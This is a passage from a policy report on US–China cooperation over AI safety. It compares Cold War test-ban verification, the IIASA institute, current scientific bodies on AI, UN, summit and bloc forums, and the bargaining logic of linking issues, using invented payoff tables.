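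Some of the disputed numbers were badly wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the ambiguous earthquakes were in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero.

Another error nearly entered a treaty. In early 1960 both governments were prepared to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts related magnitude, m, to an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, by the formula

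m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y.

A magnitude of 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for the Nevada site, where the limit would be about 10 kilotons, and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, where it would be about 2.5 kilotons. The same magnitude limit would therefore have let the United States test weapons about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could be unequal in the same way if one country's developers needed less of it to reach a given capability.

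Better data narrowed the dispute over inspections. In 1960 the United States proposed to inspect about 30% of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, which it expected to require 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. By August 1962, new research had cut the expected number of such events there to between 10 and 15 a year. At the same 30% rate, that meant three to five visits. Khrushchev was offering two or three, but Kennedy asked for eight to ten. This calculation somewhat understates the gap, because by then the American draft also covered explosions below magnitude 4.75. Still, the gap was small enough for a political decision to close. The Senate, however, probably would not have approved a full ban, even with a number of inspections that Moscow accepted.

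Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963. The American delegation brought one seismologist, Frank Press, and asked for him to meet his Soviet colleagues, but was told they were all away from Moscow or busy. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, and it included no inspections or control posts because each government expected to detect violations from outside the other's territory. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

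The dispute advanced seismology more than disarmament. American funding for seismology rose many times over from about $0.7 million a year after an official panel asked for better instruments. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the US government had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network the experts had recommended would have been about ten times better than that standard. The political opportunity for a full ban passed before scientists could show that one was verifiable.

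Scientists had more success once leaders had decided what they wanted. In 1974, the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which gave scientists a specific limit to verify. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, teams from the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements.

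### A research institute between the blocs

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was a more permanent forum. President Johnson proposed an East–West research centre in 1966, and twelve scientific organisations founded the institute in 1972. It was based in Laxenburg, near Vienna, where researchers from both blocs studied shared problems such as energy supply and pollution. It had an American director and a Soviet council chairman. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes several rules the founders adopted to protect the institute.

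IIASA's members were national academies and similar bodies rather than governments, although governments provided most of the money. The institute did no secret research, so it had little to interest spies. Its director chose the staff, which made it harder for intelligence services to place their own people. Some members wanted to approve publications in advance, but settled for a disclaimer that each paper gave only its author's views. The institute also avoided ongoing diplomatic negotiations. In 1974 its council rejected a summer exercise on the law of the sea negotiations because it considered the subject too political.

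These rules did not protect IIASA's American funding. The National Science Foundation paid the American share. In 1981 the Reagan administration halved the foundation's budget for international programmes, and the foundation chose to stop funding IIASA. A British magazine alleged that a Soviet official at the institute was spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it from the next budget, this time also citing national security.

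The US government's explanations for leaving IIASA changed over time. In *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA*, a memo of 7 October 1981, the director of the National Science Foundation gave only budget pressure and other priorities as reasons. But he also acknowledged a classified memo about the withdrawal, dated three weeks earlier, so budget pressure was probably not the only reason. In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, cited Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. Martial law began in December 1981, two months after the director's memo, so it cannot have caused the original decision, though it may have made it harder to reverse. The National Academy of Sciences, which had reviewed classified documents, wanted the United States to remain a member.

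American scientists stayed at IIASA because their government was not a member. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of the American dues, while the Soviet side paid its $1.92 million. Britain's Royal Society left, partly because of the American decision, and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that Reagan had persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. In 1986 the White House still wanted security officials to review any science-foundation grant to the institute, according to the State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant to the International Institute for Applied Systems* (1986). Full government funding returned in 1992, as the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* records.

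A joint institute for AI safety could copy much of this design, including membership through academies and a ban on secret work. But the ban would exclude some of the most important AI research. The institute's scientists could study published models and general test methods, but could not examine a company's unreleased model or test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Current scientific bodies on AI

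Four bodies now do most of the international scientific work on AI safety that matters to governments. The United States and China both have scientists or officials in three of them.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions, acting in a personal capacity | Assess AI outside the military domain, for three years | Annual reports and shorter thematic briefs |
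| International AI Safety Report | Researchers, with support from 30 countries including the US and China, the EU and the UN | Summarise the science on the safety of advanced AI | Reports since May 2024 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Improve methods for testing advanced AI and make them comparable | Joint tests and shared methods |
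| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Western and Chinese scientists | None from governments | Consensus statements |

Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, decided not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This leaves governments to draw their own conclusions and avoids the confusion of 1958, when a technical conference also had to decide how much detection was enough. The panel's first report warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for anyone to act on it, much as the seismologists' evidence did. Its next annual report will inform the second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

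Britain's science ministry led the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio was the first author of its interim edition of May 2024. The report reviews published research and includes no model tests of its own. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noticed that this report and the UN panel's cover many of the same risks, including biosecurity and labour market disruption. The overlap is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it looks, because Bengio helped lead both.

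The network of government testing bodies began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement set out to achieve technical alignment on safety research, testing and guidance. In December 2025, it changed its name and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) notes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the change to a longer-term interest in comparable ways of measuring AI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members at that time as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

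China's absence matters most in this network because the network's members run tests. In an early pilot, which included no Chinese testers, members used software that the British and Singaporean members had built and learned where their methods differed. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, launched its own initiative and invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. If the two groups develop separate methods, American and Chinese officials may compare results that measure different things.

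The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Western and Chinese scientists together in a Track 2 forum. At a meeting in Venice, participants named verification as a promising subject for joint research, but they had no power to open a laboratory or data center to inspection.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of what rivals could safely research together. They examine four risks: joint work could make AI systems everywhere more powerful, help the rival more than the leading state, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

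They then rate these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

| Area | Raises capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
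|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols have the lowest risk ratings because negotiators mostly write down what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident, or on how a company should protect a model's weights, without revealing the weights or the details of its defences. The remaining risk is commercial, because states and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own products.

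Verification is fairly safe because a checker only has to confirm or reject a claim. If a company claims that it trained a model on a certain dataset, an inspector who tests that claim learns less than one who sets out to discover what the dataset was. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector inside a data center could still notice its security systems, and a partner that helped design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

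Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are risky because testing whether a model can attack a power grid may require detailed knowledge of that grid. The group still does not advise rivals to avoid either area altogether.

The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not measure how much knowledge leaked from any real project. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas. This matters, since protocols may be safe to share precisely because they add little new knowledge. Verification looks like the better investment if the two governments ever want an agreement on restraint, since each would need a way to catch the other cheating. But its tools are immature. For instance, mathematical proofs that software meets a specification do not yet work for large language models or complex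 agents.

### The objection about capabilities and secrets

A government might reject even these projects because safety research can make AI more powerful. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find the limits of what a model can do, and developers use them to make better products. A rival that learns a new testing technique may therefore also learn how to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for someone trying to build that skill into a model.

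Rivals can partly meet this objection by choosing subjects carefully. They could test whether models produce false or biased content, and leave out cyberattacks and weapons. They could also build testing software together without sharing the most sensitive questions. Where the shared tools resemble those already in wide use, cooperation adds little to anyone's capabilities. But the safest subjects tend to be the furthest from the dangers that led the two governments to talk. For example, neither government would learn from a shared test for bias whether the other's model could help make a pathogen.

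Sharing a safeguard does not always require revealing the underlying test. The American agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile worked with Anthropic on classifiers, programs that detect requests for help with nuclear weapons. The two are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Asia Society. Chinese developers could in principle receive it too, but American officials would first have to decide whether it reveals enough about what the classifier looks for to help a criminal evade it.

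### Whether testing requires access to the model

Specialists disagree about how much access an evaluator needs, partly because they have different kinds of test in mind. Two countries can write a benchmark, or set of test questions, together and each run it on its own models without sharing them. Bucknall and colleagues therefore see limited risk in joint benchmarks. They see more in joint testing, where a partner may receive privileged access to a model and the systems around it.

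Asia Society stresses how much evaluators learn from regular contact with leading laboratories. Evaluators have to interpret unexpected results and judge how a model's behaviour depends on the way a company deploys it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the only American government body with that kind of contact. On this view, an evaluator who receives only a table of scores from abroad cannot judge whether the developer tested the model properly. The developer might have used weak prompts, or trained the model on the test questions, which would inflate its score.

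Both views are right about some tests. A shared benchmark is enough to compare two methods or to show that both sides mean the same thing by "dangerous capability", but not to check a rival's assurance that a particular model is safe. Secure computing environments might offer a compromise, since an evaluator could test a model inside one without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. Early trials suggest they can keep test data private, though rivals would still have to agree on who builds the hardware.

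The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight Chinese model, while Chinese testers can usually reach the leading American models only through the companies' services, if at all. Limiting each side to testing the models it can already obtain would favour the United States, but Chinese requests for more access raise commercial and security questions that scientists cannot settle.

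### Whether unofficial findings reached governments

Governments often act after scientists have recommended something similar, but that does not prove the scientists influenced them. Better evidence would be a specific idea that a government adopted and that is traceable to the scientists, especially if the government was not already moving toward it.

The "black boxes" of 1962 nearly meet this standard. Three American and three Soviet scientists at the tenth Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting on nuclear dangers, suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban. The Soviet government said it would consider them, then formally proposed them in November and named three possible sites. The proposal was unusual enough that Richards and Zavales could trace it to the six scientists. But Moscow also wanted the stations to replace inspections, and the scientists' idea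 did not make the West willing to accept that. The Track 2 talks changed a government's position but did not produce an agreement.

The case for the International Dialogues on AI Safety is weaker. The Venice meeting took place in September 2024, and two months later Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement did not mention verification, which the Venice participants had recommended, and American officials had been urging China to make such a promise since at least May. The meeting may have helped some Chinese advisers argue at home for human control, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

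It is harder to tell whether international forums influenced Chinese companies' safety commitments. In May 2024, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and later that year 17 companies in China signed voluntary commitments through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Chinese officials may have copied the idea, or they may have wanted similar commitments for their own reasons. Comparing drafts could show whether any of the wording came from abroad.

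The evidence of influence is somewhat better for the International AI Safety Report, although governments sponsored it, so it was never purely Track 2. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law and guide efforts to track those risks. They also said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. Shared categories are more specific evidence of influence than shared concern. But the participants spoke anonymously, and China had taken part in the report from its first edition, so Chinese experts may have helped shape the categories that Chinese officials later adopted.

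## United Nations, summit and bloc forums

Nearly all governments are absent from AI talks between the United States and China. They meet at the United Nations, at AI summits with a different host country each time, and in groups led by one of the two rivals. The topics these forums discuss depend largely on their membership.

A universal forum such as the UN can claim to speak for everyone, which matters because people use AI everywhere. But its agenda tends to follow its majority, and most UN members want equipment, training and money. A group of like-minded states can agree faster, but it cannot bind a rival outside it. For example, a G7 rule on reporting AI accidents would not cover an accident in Shanghai.

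The host of a forum has influence because it usually chooses the guests, the title and the first draft. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) treats this convening power as separate from technological strength. A host can also avoid negotiation by issuing a chair's statement, which no other country has to sign, as China did at its World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese chair urged countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (MLex, 2026). The statement is evidence of what Beijing was willing to say in public, but it doesn't show that the guests agreed to strengthen their safeguards.

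### The UN Global Dialogue

UN members promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly established the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also created the scientific panel. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the dialogue's mandate is for governments, companies, researchers and advocacy groups to exchange good practices, share national experience and build common approaches. Participants cannot make binding rules there.

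The organisers divided the discussion into four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the gap between countries with and without AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy systems
- human rights and human oversight

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 of the 193 member states attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on the gap between countries, mainly about access and capacity-building (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the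 United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). China calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, but it sent a much more senior speaker to the Shanghai conference it hosted eleven days later, which President Xi opened himself.

Before the session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. Governments may still care about safety, since a ranking doesn't show how far apart the priorities are. The split probably reflects how few governments have a frontier developer at home. If each government's answer counts equally, the two states with most of the frontier laboratories have little weight in the total.

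Capacity-building and safety also overlap. A government that cannot trace a cyberattack by an AI agent leaves its neighbours less safe. Training investigators would serve both aims, whereas a new data center would add computing power without making any model safer. The co-chairs' summary of the dialogue included calls for developing countries to gain the ability to govern AI as well as use it.

In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some specialists saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The format makes detailed work difficult. If each of the 163 delegations spoke once for four minutes, the speeches would fill nearly eleven hours of a two-day meeting. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*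 (2026) for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made. Only one more session is authorised, so governments have little time to show such progress.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began outside the UN. No permanent organisation runs it, and each host has changed the agenda.

Britain held the first AI summit, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, began to act on the danger by agreeing with leading companies on testing models before release.

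South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting in Seoul in May 2024. Its aims were safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration. In a second text, ministers from a larger group promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The United States supported both texts. China attended the ministers' session but signed neither, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the developers' safety commitments.

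France devoted much of the agenda of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to investment, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Britain, by contrast, complained that the text did too little to address national security.

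More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States had declined to sign the previous summit's declaration. One of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes was safe and trusted AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

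| Summit | United States | China | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | One of three aims |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Small part of a broad agenda |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | One of seven themes |

The change of American president in January 2025 explains the American refusal in Paris better than any new evidence about AI. The Trump administration then signed in New Delhi, showing that it would accept a multilateral text if it imposed no rules. The Bletchley declaration imposed no rules either, but it concentrated on dangers from frontier models, which gave later negotiators a definite subject. By New Delhi, the hosts had widened the subject so much that two signatories could agree on the text while caring about entirely different parts of it.

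### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia and ten African countries, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 signatories.

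The founding agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), any state may join. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and set up working groups. WAICO's three priorities are building capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but testing frontier models is not among the priorities. The Council could later create a working group for testing, though few members besides China have the experts to staff it.

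WAICO was not yet operating in late November 2026. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, the first by any signatory. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was still working to bring the body into operation, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

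For now, WAICO's members benefit mostly from what China itself offers. At the Shanghai conference, Xi announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments.

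They also noted that it had few African members, which is only partly fair. Thirteen of the first 37 members were African, more than from any other region except Asia, though most African states did not join. A Chinese research centre estimates that these 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

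No G7 or EU state has joined WAICO, and neither has India. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) suggests that EU states prefer their own regulation and that India was put off by Pakistan's membership. It is less clear why Thailand did not sign, since its prime minister attended the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, according to the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026). Governments may want to know what the organisation will do before they join.

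According to Hárs, China works through existing bodies where it can gain influence, as at the World Trade Organization, and builds its own where Western states keep control, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. But WAICO so far has no rules that contradict another institution's, and its agreement includes a promise to support the UN, so it is not yet a case of contested multilateralism.

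WAICO could still affect safety without authority over anyone. The Business Times' *Waico* argues that it could shape how countries use AI. For example, a member that built its public services on Chinese models might find it cheapest to adopt Chinese security tests as well. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or, in practice, spread Chinese standards.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the American counterpart, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

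Pax Silica offers members a place in supply chains that the United States considers secure. After the June summit, the State Department announced funding for three projects, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. The projects are meant to develop a system that checks where chips and minerals come from and speeds trusted shipments through customs, with a trial in Panama's ports. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise questioned what else the initiative had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which the initiative did not guarantee. They were worried because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5.

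| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Organisation founded by an intergovernmental agreement | Nonbinding declaration |
| Members | 38 signatories by November 2026 | 24 signatories by June 2026 |
| What members can expect | Training, technology partnerships, a vote on new rules | Supply-chain partnerships, project funding, faster customs |
| Could the other rival join? | Yes under the agreement, but the US rejects such bodies | Very unlikely, since it aims to reduce reliance on China |
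| Work on frontier safety | General aim of reducing risks | None as a main task |

The United States could formally join WAICO, but it would be joining a Shanghai-based body whose members China recruited. China's partners could outvote it if the Council decided by majority, though it could block them if the Council required consensus. Chinese membership of Pax Silica would make even less sense, because the initiative exists largely to give its members alternatives to China, the dominant processor of rare earths.

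Smaller states do not always have to choose between the two agreements. Kazakhstan has signed both, and its president travelled to Shanghai to praise WAICO. China also invited the European Commission to join WAICO, even though the EU was already in Pax Silica, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), relaying a report from the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. If the EU wanted contact without membership, observer status would be an obvious compromise. It might let European officials learn how Chinese agencies test models, although neither organisation was designed for such exchanges.

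### APEC, the G20 and the G7

Older economic forums also produce texts on AI, but leaders often use them mainly as an occasion to meet.

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Taiwan, and decides by consensus. China chaired it in 2026. The July programme for ministers and officials included plans for a joint ministerial statement on digital technology and AI, and separate initiatives on AI development and data for growth. All 21 members could expect to gain from work on these subjects, none of which required the United States and China to discuss the control of frontier models.

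At the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for open trade and technology, while Trump spoke against "globalist" AI regulation. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders that investment in AI was helping to offset the damage from high energy prices. WFTV reported that big-power politics overshadowed the official agenda. APEC gave Trump and Xi an occasion to meet, but they reached their understanding on human control of AI in a separate meeting, without the other 19 members.

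The G7 does not include China. Its summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 produced nine declarations, and the leaders' clearest commitments on AI were about protecting children. They called for age-appropriate AI systems and joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks, although ministers had updated it in May.

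More of the discussion about frontier AI took place outside these texts than in them. The leaders had a working lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, and the talks at Évian covered incident sharing and supply chains. The companies could describe their models better than most of the officials in the room, but they also had an interest in the rules, and no Chinese laboratory was there to give another account. France invited several non-members, including Brazil and Kenya, which signed the WAICO agreement a month later. They evidently saw no contradiction in attending the Western summit and joining China's organisation.

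The G20 includes both rivals and most large developing economies. In 2019 it endorsed common AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Turbov regards the group as an example of insulation from geopolitical tension, because successive presidencies built on each other's AI work. Events since late 2025 support that view less. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit that November, where the others adopted a declaration that included an AI for Africa initiative. The United States then took over the presidency and excluded South Africa from the 2026 meetings.

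G20 leaders have not yet adopted a text on AI for 2026, since they meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American presidency reduced the agenda to cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technology, so any statement on AI is likely to stress growth. The summit may matter more for safety if American and Chinese officials use it to settle how their incident channel will work, but neither government has announced plans to do so.

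### Whether AI needs universal governance

The United States, China and many smaller states disagree about whether AI should have worldwide rules. The Trump administration thinks global regulation would slow American companies and give foreign governments power over them. This worry has some basis, because in a universal body, governments that censor their own citizens would have a say in rules about what AI systems may tell people. States without AI laboratories could also vote for restrictions that would burden others.

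But the administration accepted that some dangers require foreign help when it agreed to an incident channel with China. A few bilateral agreements would be of little use if criminals in a third country ran a modified open-weight model on servers rented in a fourth, because Washington would need help from governments with which it had no agreement.

China argues for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, says AI governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented. Jia told the Geneva dialogue that countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This position appeals to governments that rely on Chinese technology and fear American pressure to give it up.

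China also risks little by taking this position, because the General Assembly can't bind it and a majority of members share its interest in access and development. China founded WAICO and presents it as a support for the UN, but WAICO adds another body to the fragmented system that the newspaper criticises. China's stress on national sovereignty would also make inspection difficult. Letting testers with a UN mandate examine a Chinese frontier model before release would make Beijing's case much more convincing, but Beijing has not offered to do so.

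Many other states want to take part in whatever forum writes the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The African Union has called since 2024 for global mechanisms that reflect developing countries' views. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has AI agreements with the United States, China and India but has not adopted any of their models.

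Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and security, pursued by different means. They had expected a split along geopolitical lines. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants citizens to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, while APEC relies on officials to approve such a system before use. Turbov argues that governments could accept each other's methods as equivalent where those methods protect people equally well.

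That could help a company selling a medical system in several countries. It helps much less with loss of control over a frontier model, because a state can have excellent transparency rules but no influence over a laboratory abroad. What governments write in documents may also differ from what they enforce. A seat in a universal forum gives a small state a chance to object, but it doesn't give its officials access to a model or the skill to test it.

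Smaller states have some leverage outside formal meetings. They buy AI services, host data centers and control ports and minerals that Pax Silica needs. They would also have to investigate incidents on their territory, whatever the United States and China agreed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. If the two countries published an agreed definition of an AI incident, other governments could use it in their reporting rules, and the New York session in May 2027 would have a concrete text to discuss.

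## How linking AI safety to other issues changes a bargain

The United States and China could agree on a definition of an AI incident without either giving up much. Admitting foreign inspectors to a data center would be a much larger concession, and a government might ask for lower tariffs in return. This would be an example of issue linkage, which means making agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, calls this linkage politics.

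Two issues are linked when a negotiator makes agreement on one a condition of agreement on the other. A negotiator could do this, for example, by letting the other side understand that there would be no coal contract without the AI incident channel. The results of September 2026 covered AI, coal and tariffs, but covering them together does not prove that either government would have withheld one to get another.

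Governments link issues for several purposes. In a side payment, one government compensates the other for a concession by conceding on another issue. In a threat, it withholds a benefit until the other concedes. In shared enforcement, both accept that whoever breaks one agreement will lose the others too.

### Related and unrelated issues

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, distinguishes tactical linkage, which joins unrelated issues, from substantive linkage, which joins issues that affect each other. If China reported AI accidents in exchange for lower tariffs on its furniture, the link would be tactical. Linking an AI incident channel to a crisis line between rival militaries would be substantive, because an escaped AI agent could reach a military network. Haas expects knowledge to drive substantive linkage. As experts and officials learn how problems are connected, they redefine the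 issues and start to negotiate them together.

People can disagree about whether issues belong together. Haas considered the law of the sea negotiations "premature" packaging because the resources had little in common beyond lying in or under the water. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes and rejects this judgement. A tactical link can also hold a coalition together. Haas cites Robert Rothstein's view that developing countries combined many commodities in one UN price scheme mainly to keep their diverse group united.

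Links between related issues can last longer than links between unrelated ones. If an AI agreement depends on furniture tariffs, a change in the furniture market can remove one side's reason to continue. Two agreements about the same escaped agent are less exposed to such changes, though agreements on related issues can be harder to enforce together.

### Side payments

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) attributed much of the linkage that drew public attention in the 1970s to governments trying to extend their power on one issue to others. They argued that linkage could also work like ordinary exchange, allowing governments to reach more agreements that benefit both sides.

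The payoffs in the table and all the other payoffs and probabilities below are invented. Each payoff is a government's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

| | Pairing A: US | Pairing A: China | Pairing B: US | Pairing B: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deal | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade deal | −1 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| Both together | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

In pairing A, China would reject the safety deal alone and the United States would reject the trade deal alone. Together the deals are worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China, so both governments sign. In pairing B, both would sign the safety deal alone. But if the United States insists on adding the trade deal, China would lose 2 by accepting the package, so it refuses and both governments lose a safety deal they wanted.

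Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, uses the term "zone of possible agreement" for the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, as in pairing A, or shrink or eliminate it, as in pairing B.

If the units are comparable between countries, the two pairings also differ in total value. Each deal in pairing A produces a net gain of 2, although one side loses. The trade deal in pairing B produces a net loss of 1, because China loses 3 and the United States gains only 2. The United States could make the package acceptable by giving China a further concession worth at least 2, but it would then keep at most 1, no more than it would gain from the safety deal alone. Negotiators therefore have a reason to link deals that are valuable overall but leave one side worse off, and to keep a safety deal separate when both sides already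 want it.

Instead of linking issues, governments could pay each other to cooperate on AI safety. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* calls such payments and issue linkage probably the most popular proposals for persuading more countries to join a coalition. Rival governments would find cash payments for safety hard to defend at home, but each can present a tariff cut as part of a good trade deal.

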